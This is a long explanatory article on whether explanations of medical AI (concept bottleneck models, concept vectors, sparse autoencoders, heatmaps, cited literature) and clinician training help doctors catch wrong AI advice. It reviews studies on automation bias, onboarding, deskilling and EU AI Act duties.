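A model's score for a finding can contain more information about the diagnosis than the finding itself. It can also contain information about other findings. In one medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using findings such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the findings the model scores. If the model detects hints of spread and includes them in the score for grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will also erase those hints, and the recommendation will change for a reason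 unrelated to grade.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the design is at fault, because training a unit to predict a finding doesn't stop it from carrying other information. The simplest remedy is to train the part that predicts findings independently of the part that uses them, and to pass only "present" or "absent" between them. Parisini and colleagues point out that such a model cannot leak by their definition.

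*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the best defence of leakage. Lists of findings are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed findings will be inaccurate. In a bird task with only 22 concepts, a leak-free model was right 48% of the time, compared with 73% for a model with 500 additional unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the unnamed part supplies what the list lacks while each concept's own information stays in a known place, where a user can change it. To encourage this, the developer penalises the model for wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. With this penalty, the model with 500 extra units responded well to corrections, and an average of 4.3 of its five most important units for each species were also in the leak-free model's top five.

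This answers the complaint that leaky models cannot be corrected, but it is less convincing about supervision. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions when the list of findings is incomplete. But a leak-free model's diagnosis depends only on the findings displayed, so a clinician can trace it even when the list is too short to give the right answer. With the leaky model, a clinician could confirm all 22 findings and still not know what drove the diagnosis. A display could at least show how much of the score came from the named findings, so that a clinician could be more careful when the rest decided the diagnosis.

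### Concept activation vectors

Many hospitals already own systems whose developers never used clinical findings in training. Kim and colleagues designed their method for such systems. It looks for a direction inside the trained network that corresponds to a concept:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as lesions with a blue-whitish veil, and a set of random images. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 images per concept.
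2. Run all of them through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers in one of its internal layers.
3. Fit a flat boundary that separates the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each melanoma image, calculate how the network's score for "melanoma" changes when the activations move a tiny step along v.
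5. Report the share of melanoma images for which the score rises.

The calculation in step 4 is a directional derivative:

> sensitivity = (gradient of the melanoma score) · v

If the gradient is (0.5, -0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.40 - 0.12 = 0.28, so a little more "veil" raises the melanoma score. If the sensitivity is positive for 84 of 100 melanoma images, the concept's score is 0.84.

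Any two sets of images will produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5.

They applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the network was sensitive to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade. This was consistent with the network often grading mild disease as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. However, the method offers no simple way to do so, which Koh and colleagues consider a serious weakness. They also reported that findings recovered from a finished network were less accurate than those from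 a bottleneck model.

The direction used to represent a concept can itself be misleading. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that this direction can differ between layers, mix related concepts and depend on where in the image a concept appears. It recommends checking several layers and testing whether related concepts overlap as expected. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) raises the more basic problem that the direction that best separates two groups of images may not be the one in which the concept changes the activations.

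For example, suppose a network has two internal numbers, and the first responds to both veils and lighting but the second only to lighting. The classifier detects veils by subtracting the second number from the first, so v points along (1, -1), even though adding a veil changes only the first number. If the melanoma score depends only on the second number and rises with it, veils have no effect on the score, but the method would show them lowering it. *Navigating Neural Space* recommends estimating how the activations change when the concept is present, and found that this located concepts more precisely.

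Even a correct score describes only how the network behaves across a class of images. A hospital could use it to learn, before purchase, that a melanoma detector is sensitive to pen marks. A list of the findings detected in a particular mole is more useful to the dermatologist examining it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without naming them in advance. Sparse autoencoders work on foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images, most of them unlabelled. A foundation model turns each new image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each number usually mixes several unrelated concepts.

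The autoencoder rewrites the embedding using a much larger dictionary of possible features. It gives every feature a score, keeps the K highest, sets the others to zero and uses what is left to approximate the original embedding. Training reduces the error in this approximation. Because only a few features can be active at once, the approximation is most accurate when each of them stands for something that recurs across images, such as fluid around a lung. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

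Medical results are recent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features per image preserved 87.8% of the original embeddings' performance on later tasks, and five were enough to retrieve similar images almost as well as the full embedding. *Glyph* (November 2026) combines features from scans, written reports and laboratory results into one list per patient. Sparse autoencoders often find many narrow features and miss the broad ones. To address this, *Glyph* makes small portions of its dictionary of features rebuild the embedding by themselves, so they have to capture general concepts, while larger portions add detail.

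These features could reveal findings that medicine has not named, but a feature's name is a guess about what its images have in common. In the study of medical images, a language model checked the names, but that check does not show that a radiologist would recognise the same finding on a new film. The model's diagnosis may also not depend on the feature. To find out, a developer has to switch the feature off and see whether the output changes.

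For now, the method suits developers better than clinicians. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses it to investigate why MedGemma, Google's medical model, sometimes changes its answer when a user rewords the question. The paper's autoencoder has about 16,000 features. About 77 of them are active for each fragment of text, which is too many for a physician to read at the bedside.

### Testing the findings and their link to the diagnosis

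Before clinicians see a concept-based explanation, its developer should test each finding separately, because an average can hide serious failures. If only 5% of lesions have a veil, a model that never reports one is still 95% accurate on veils, so the developer needs to measure how often the model detects each finding when it is present and how often it reports the finding when it is absent. Even with an average accuracy of 91%, a skin model that checks for 22 findings will make about two mistakes per image.

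The next test is faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. A leak-free bottleneck model is designed so that its diagnosis depends only on the findings it reports, which makes that step of the explanation faithful. But the model may detect a finding from something other than the finding itself. For example, it might report an enlarged heart because the image shows a pacemaker, and the report would usually be right. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the image influenced each concept and found nothing that matched the concept's meaning. This result is hard to interpret because the study used the same family of pixel-based methods that the concept approach is meant to replace.

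Changing the image is a more direct test. Koh and colleagues trained models on birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched their species, then tested them with the backgrounds swapped. The standard model's error rate rose to 63%, and the jointly trained concept bottleneck model's to 48%. Using concepts made the model less dependent on the background, but the background still affected it considerably.

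Corrections need testing too, because findings can depend on each other. *TRACE* (2026) uses brain scans to assess whether a glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour, is responding to treatment. Its concepts include tumour measurements, the percentage change since an earlier scan and whether that change crosses a threshold. Correcting the most influential concepts first sharply improved its performance. When the developers corrected concepts in random order, performance fell below the uncorrected level after more than two corrections, because a corrected measurement could contradict an uncorrected percentage. Software could avoid this by recalculating everything that depends on a measurement whenever a clinician changes it.

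### What people do with the findings

The largest experiment on people using bottleneck models involved no clinicians. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 members of the public to tell either fraudulent emails from legitimate ones or one species of sparrow from another. Each person judged ten items, and the AI was right on eight. Its six concepts included "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

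| Help given | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, seeing the AI's concepts made people significantly more accurate than having no help, but not significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer. One result was encouraging for supervision: when the AI misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. In the sparrow task, there was no significant difference between these groups when the AI was wrong.

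About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. This may be because people who choose to edit are more diligent. Bogani and colleagues note that excluding non-editors made no such difference in the email task, which makes diligence a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. They recommend concepts that are easy to identify and tasks in which users are unsure of themselves.

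A much smaller study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), did involve doctors. Its 12 participants had expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, with help from a model that was right on seven of the images. Seven participants edited the model's findings, making 93 changes in all.

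The edits generally made the findings more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the diagnosis. The model evidently weighted the findings differently from a dermatologist, so a correction that mattered to the doctor could have little effect on the model's diagnosis. Participants who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Every participant saw the findings, so the study cannot show whether seeing them helped.

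Furby and colleagues see a benefit in how often participants agreed with the model. Participants agreed with its original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they edited a finding, close to its 70% accuracy, and on 82% of the other images. But doctors probably edit when they already have doubts, so editing may not explain the lower agreement. Agreeing with a model on 70% of cases is also useful only if those are the cases it gets right.

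### Medical knowledge in explanations of insulin doses

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tried to make lists of variable weights agree with medical knowledge. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanations extend SHAP so that pairs of variables, as well as single ones, can be assigned a share of the prediction.

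The first version made medical mistakes. One patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The explanation stated that this combination lowered the recommended dose, when it should have been a reason to raise it. Three specialists reviewed explanations like this one, and engineers turned their objections into five types of constraint. When the program calculates the weights, it now pays a penalty for breaking a constraint:

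> total penalty = (mismatch with the dosing model) + sum of λ_k × (violation of constraint k)

Three endocrinologists then compared explanations for 40 cases without knowing which version they were reading. The share of items with the right variable, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

This improvement may make the explanations less faithful to the model. The constraints changed the explanations but not the dosing model. If the model did lower the dose when glucose rose, the original explanation was correct about the model and exposed a dangerous flaw. The revised explanation would hide that flaw by describing medically sensible behavior that the model lacks. Constraining the dosing model itself would avoid the problem, since a medically sound explanation could then also be accurate.

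He and colleagues tested the system with eight clinicians and 40 cases. The clinicians chose doses first without help, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with that recommendation and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| Help given | Average error in units | Confidence out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
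| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

He and colleagues conclude that the dose alone contributed little while the explanation made a significant difference. But the further improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Everyone also went through the conditions in the same order with the same cases, so some of the gain may come from practice. The improvement was concentrated among the four junior clinicians. Senior clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy changed little.

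For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanation with a faulty one by shuffling the variables and their weights, but kept the AI's recommended dose the same. Experts confirmed that none of the resulting items was medically plausible. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians read the explanations and were not merely reassured by having one.

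The result is hard to interpret further because the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence. The score falls both when clinicians sensibly lose confidence after reading a nonsensical explanation and when they make the harmful error of abandoning a good dose because of one. The experiment also paired bad explanations with the system's ordinary advice. It did not test a wrong dose with a medically convincing explanation, the combination most likely to mislead a supervising clinician.

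### Citing the medical literature

Another approach shows clinicians published evidence for or against the AI's advice instead of explaining how the model works. In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), Qian Yang and colleagues studied how clinicians check each other's suggestions and found that they often turn to research papers. They built a prototype that used GPT-3, an early language model, to find and summarise studies relevant to the AI's advice. Clinicians from three specialties responded well to it, but the study did not establish whether they caught more errors.

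Later systems first search for documents and then write an answer with links to them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Almanac, a research system published in 2024, did this with medical guidelines and reference works. But Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited.

A good citation can help clinicians check claims that a patient's clinical findings can't confirm. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment could check a patient's triglycerides but not GPT-4o's rule that statins take priority. A link to the guideline would have let them check the rule too, provided they had time to read it. Citations help less with the pneumonia X-ray. An article can describe how pneumonia usually looks, but the physician still has to decide whether the haze on this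 X-ray is infection or fluid.

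## The view that clinicians must be trained

A guideline link, a heatmap or a confidence score is useful only to a clinician who knows how to use it. The physician with the pneumonia film may never have learned that a model can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, or that this system does badly on films taken at the bedside. Some medical educators, researchers and lawmakers therefore give priority to training.

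"Training" covers three activities. AI literacy is general knowledge, such as why a language model can invent facts. Clinicians can learn it in a classroom without using any particular product, so a physician could do well on a literacy course and still know nothing about the hospital's X-ray software. Onboarding teaches clinicians about one AI system before they start to use it, including the kinds of patient for whom it tends to be wrong. Learning in use comes from seeing how the system's advice turns out.

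### What EU law asks of hospitals

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 to organisations that supply or use AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty on 27 July 2026. Under the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know, how they will use the system and which people it will affect. They do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. A hospital that offers its doctors a sensible course has probably complied,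 even if some of them learn little from it.

Article 26 is stricter because it concerns the people who supervise the AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". But the Omnibus postponed this duty to the same dates as Articles 13 and 14, which is August 2028 for AI in medical devices. In December 2026, an EU hospital must therefore support its doctors' AI literacy, but Article 26 does not yet require it to assign a competent person to oversee its X-ray software.

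Neither article says how to test competence. Interface, a policy institute, proposes that anyone who oversees a high-risk system be able to recognise malfunctions and know when to override it, and that employers reassess these skills at least once a year and whenever the system changes. Interface advises against certificates for now, partly because the existing validated tests of AI literacy are meant for students and the general public. A doctor could also answer every question about AI correctly and still accept a wrong diagnosis from it, so trials that measure what trained doctors do provide more useful evidence.

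### Literacy courses and wrong advice

Before their traffic-light trial, Qazi and colleagues ran two others in Pakistan with physicians who had taken a course on language models. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 licensed physicians took the course and then worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a language model as well as conventional resources. They scored 71.4%, and the other half, who had only conventional resources, scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

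The paper concludes that physicians critically need AI education. The trial doesn't show this, because every participant had taken the course and only access to the model varied. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, which suggests that even after the course they didn't use it to full advantage. They may have rejected correct advice, asked poor questions or not consulted the model at all.

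The other trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested supervision more directly. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. All could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. Half the physicians had sound recommendations for every case, while the other half had recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six.

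Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9%, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole drop came from the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of them and made the first-choice diagnosis wrong in roughly 37 more cases out of every 100. Consulting the model was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants did, so the harm to those who read the flawed advice was probably greater.

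Trained physicians are still vulnerable to wrong advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course was useless or prevented a larger loss. The table shows both possibilities, using made-up figures for the untrained physicians.

| Physicians | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained, as measured | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points |
| Untrained, if the course helps | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
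| Untrained, if the course does nothing | 85% | 73% | 12 points |

A trial that filled in the missing rows would also have to check doctors' scores with sound advice, because a course that makes them suspicious of all advice will reduce the loss from flawed advice partly by making them reject correct advice.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a course is not enough. In the traffic-light trial, reliability cues raised the scores of physicians who were already trained, so the training had left room for improvement. The short briefing in the Geneva workshops also barely changed what participants wanted from AI.

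Medical schools have begun to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 185 second-year students who had not yet started their hospital placements. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, each student ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who had done worst on their own gained the most.

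Students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who had improved and those who had got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy had not changed. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had done so for the better. Shortly after a lecture on AI's limitations, 26 students ended up further from the right answer, but the pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show what effect the lecture had.

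Hayden and colleagues recommend combining lectures with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, suggests more demanding exercises. Clinicians would first assess the patient independently, practise on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, and pause to reconsider whenever the advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside. This seems more promising than a lecture because clinicians would practise the skill they need. However, they might also learn to expect the exercise's error rate. If half the simulated advice is wrong, a doctor may become too ready to override a system that is right 95% of the time.

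### What pathologists wanted to know first

Much of the interest in onboarding goes back to a 2019 study by Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to learn about the system's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and what Cai and colleagues call its "subjective point-of-view", such as whether it tended to be strict or lenient in borderline cases.

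The pathologists compared this to knowing a colleague. A pathologist who asks for a second opinion usually knows whether the colleague tends to overcall cancer, and gives less weight to a cancer diagnosis from one who does. A clinician has no such history with a new AI system. The interviews covered what pathologists wanted, so they don't show that the information would have improved diagnoses.

### Teaching people where they misjudge the AI

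Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method for producing this kind of instruction automatically. It has five steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers that the AI did not train on. Record what people decide without the AI, and separately record when they rely on it without any instruction.
2. For each case, work out whether a person would do better to use the AI's answer or to ignore it.
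3. Convert the cases into lists of numbers so that similar cases lie close together, and search for groups of neighbouring cases in which people tend to make the wrong choice about relying on the AI.
4. Have a language model describe each group in words.
5. Teach people about each group with an example and feedback.

The third step is the core of the method. The program looks for the group and the instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", that give the largest gain:

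> gain = sum over cases in the group of (loss from what people do now - loss from following the instruction)

The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the gain is the number of errors that the instruction would prevent. A group must also be large enough to be worth teaching but small enough to be specific, and the same choice must be right for most of its cases. The program adds one group at a time until it has enough.

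Suppose a hospital used this method for its chest X-ray system and found three groups of 100 films each. The figures are illustrative and assume that, within each group, physicians rely on the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong.

| Group of 100 films | AI right | Physician alone right | Physician uses the AI's answer | Right now | Best instruction | Right if followed | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
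| Taken at the bedside | 60 | 75 | 80% | 63 | Ignore | 75 | 12 |
| Patients under 50 | 95 | 80 | 50% | 87.5 | Use | 95 | 7.5 |
| Pacemaker visible | 60 | 75 | 5% | 74.25 | Ignore | 75 | 0.75 |

The AI is equally bad at reading bedside films and films with a pacemaker. But physicians already distrust it when they see a pacemaker, so a lesson about that would waste their time. A list of the AI's weaknesses would give both kinds of film equal space. The method also addresses under-reliance by finding groups in which physicians trust the AI too little, like the patients under 50.

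Describing a group is hard because a summary of what its members have in common may also fit many cases outside it. The language model first receives 15 examples from inside the group and five from outside. The program then searches for outside cases that match the description too well and inside cases that match it badly, and prompts the model to revise it. In one example, the group consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description left out that there were no cars, because captions rarely mention what is absent. After two rounds of counterexamples, it read "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions."

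The teaching starts with a few practice cases and a one-page card that gives the AI's inputs, training data and accuracy, overall and on subgroups. Each lesson then presents a case from one of the groups. The learner answers with the AI's answer available, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. After that, the program describes the larger group the case belongs to and shows how well people and the AI do on it. Learners repeat the lessons they got wrong. In an earlier version, learners had to describe the groups themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those who did made significantly better decisions afterwards.

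Mozannar and colleagues tested the new version on two tasks. When people had to decide whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. It had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects with advice from GPT-3.5. Showing people, next to each question, the recommendation to use or ignore the AI made their results worse when they had no onboarding.

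The participants in both tasks were members of the public recruited online, not clinicians. Radiologists may gain less, because they already know which films are hard to read, or they may gain more, because terms like "bedside film" are precise and familiar to them. A hospital would also need many cases with confirmed diagnoses, and clinicians with time to read them both with and without the AI. It might have to repeat much of this after a major update to the system.

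The method is also limited as a way of teaching oversight, because its only instructions are "use" and "ignore". Mozannar and colleagues left a third option, combining one's own judgement with the AI's, for future work. A physician who follows the lesson about patients under 50 will accept all five errors the AI makes in every 100 films. Average accuracy is higher, at 95% rather than 87.5%, but nobody is checking those films any more. The lesson would support supervision better if it showed physicians where to look hardest and left the decision about each film to them.

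### Tutorials for radiologists

At least one study has tested onboarding on specialists. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, recruited 20 participants, most of them qualified radiologists, from seven Dutch hospitals. The AI system detected lung nodules on CT scans and estimated whether they were cancerous. Every participant first completed a tutorial that used three scans to illustrate what the system could do, when it raised false alarms and what it missed. In one version participants only read the information, and in the other they also answered four questions about the system and received feedback.

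The tutorials raised the average score on an 11-question test of the system's capabilities and limitations from 5.7 to 8.6. The tutorial with questions was no better than the one without. Scores did not rise further after people used the system on seven more scans, which suggests that clinicians may not pick up this knowledge just by working with an AI for a short time.

It is much less clear whether the knowledge improved their decisions. The radiologists assessed each scan alone, then saw the AI's findings and could revise their assessment. Across 140 assessments, they changed their follow-up advice 12 times. Seven of the changes turned wrong advice into right advice and one did the reverse, so the number of correct recommendations rose from 94 to 100. The type of tutorial did not significantly affect how often radiologists changed their assessments. Because every participant had a tutorial,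 the study can't show whether having one helps radiologists use the AI better.

The experiment also varied the amount of explanation. Half the participants saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and the shape of its edge, while the other half saw only the AI's findings and its confidence. Trust fell significantly over the seven scans among those who saw the features. Some of them had noticed that the AI gave different cancer predictions for nodules with the same listed features.

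Their doubts were justified, because two expert radiologists, rather than the AI, had written these lists. Participants did not know this, but they noticed that the features could not fully account for the AI's predictions. Supervisors should scrutinize explanations in this way, although the lower trust did not significantly change how often participants revised their assessments.

### Learning from how patients fare

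If clinicians learned from experience when to trust an AI, they would need less formal training. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether they do. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports two online experiments with 223 physicians, who had about 12 years of professional experience on average. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

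The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it did nothing. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

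| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

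One reason may be that the physicians' own choices produced misleading evidence. With the effective drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and about 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 65% of the first group would recover and 48% of the second. A physician who looked only at who recovered would conclude that the labels were right, but the gap arose because more of the first group had received the drug. To avoid this mistake, a physician would have to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. The average physician had only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group to compare.

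This can't be the whole explanation, because patients recovered no more often with the useless drug than without it. Physicians who gave it more often also rated it more highly. They had seen many patients take the drug and get better, and apparently gave too little weight to those who got better without it. Psychologists call this a causal illusion.

The experiments were artificial in ways that probably made physicians more trusting. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and they had no other information about the patients. But their feedback was immediate, complete and always correct, which is far better than a hospital provides. No group worked without labels or with labels from a human expert. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based, so the physicians' trust may have little to do with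 AI in particular. In a DHInsights article, Vinas suggests that training in critical thinking, which these experiments did not test, could help because it has reduced causal illusions in other research.

Hospital records show that clinicians change how they respond to an AI over time, but they don't show whether clinicians get better at judging it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

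The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are false alarms. A radiologist who rejects 12 flags could be catching 12 false alarms, or dismissing 12 real clots and accepting every false alarm. The rejection rate is the same in both cases. The rate also varied widely, with some radiologists rejecting half of all flags and others accepting nearly all of them.

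Follow-up scans help only a little in judging whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of these later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment can also make a clot disappear within a month.

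*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from primary care clinics in Nairobi. A language-model system called AI Consult reviewed clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a red alert when it found a likely serious mistake. Over time, clinicians who saw the alerts made fewer of these mistakes before any alert appeared. They also made fewer when recording the patient's history, so the improvement was not just a result of earlier alerts in the same visit improving later steps.

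These clinicians were learning medicine from the AI, not learning to supervise it. The AI's alerts also defined what counted as a mistake. If the AI wrongly flagged a sound treatment, clinicians would learn to avoid that treatment, and the number of red alerts would still fall. The clinicians who most often left red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect these clinicians had stopped paying attention.

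### Keeping the skill that oversight needs

Training can also fail because clinicians lose skills they already have. A physician can catch an AI's errors only if they can read the film without it, and that ability may fade if the AI does most of the reading.

The effect of such a loss can be calculated for a task with two possible answers. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the physician reads every case independently, and their errors are unrelated. If the physician is right 80% of the time, they disagree with 80 of the AI's 100 errors and 180 of its 900 correct answers, so they are right in 31% of the disagreements. If the physician's accuracy falls to 70%, they disagree with 70 of the errors and 270 of the correct answers, so they are right in 21% of the disagreements. The less accurate physician notices fewer errors and has less reason to act on a disagreement.

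The best-known evidence that this happens comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the video, then used it for some procedures and not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large, given that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

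But the study compared two periods and did not randomise exposure to AI, and other things changed between the periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the number of procedures had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

Another figure from the study supports this caution. After the system was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before without AI. In randomised trials, such systems have usually raised detection. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or something else had lowered detection in both groups, such as a heavier workload or a healthier mix of patients.

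The obvious remedy is regular practice without the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, a review, likewise calls for training that maintains core skills alongside skill with AI. Occasional practice may not be enough, because the Polish centres still performed 648 of the 1,382 later procedures (47%) without AI. If the AI did cause the decline, it did so within three months, in doctors who were working without it almost half the time.

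## Do explanations help clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice?

A doctor who can still read films alone will sometimes disagree with the AI and must then work out which of them is wrong. To find out whether an explanation helps with this, experimenters need to measure how often doctors follow correct advice separately from how often they follow incorrect advice.

Few studies have measured clinicians' responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals using AI advice. Only 13 of the 45 analysed the two kinds of advice separately, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Among the studies that tested whether explanations affected performance, explanations improved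 it in five, made no difference in six and lowered it in two. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more incorrect advice, and these included two of the five in which performance improved.

### Heatmaps, boxes and text on chest X-rays

In the best-known early test, a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each assessed nine patients with respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray.

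Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that attributed heart failure to overweight patients, and its heatmap highlighted their body fat. Clinicians were correct about 73% of the time without AI, and the table shows how each kind of help changed their accuracy.

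| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | -11.3 points | -9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Clinicians who understood the heatmaps should have ignored the biased models and avoided most of the loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaws to be obvious and had expected participants to notice them. In an example from Michigan Engineering, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs.

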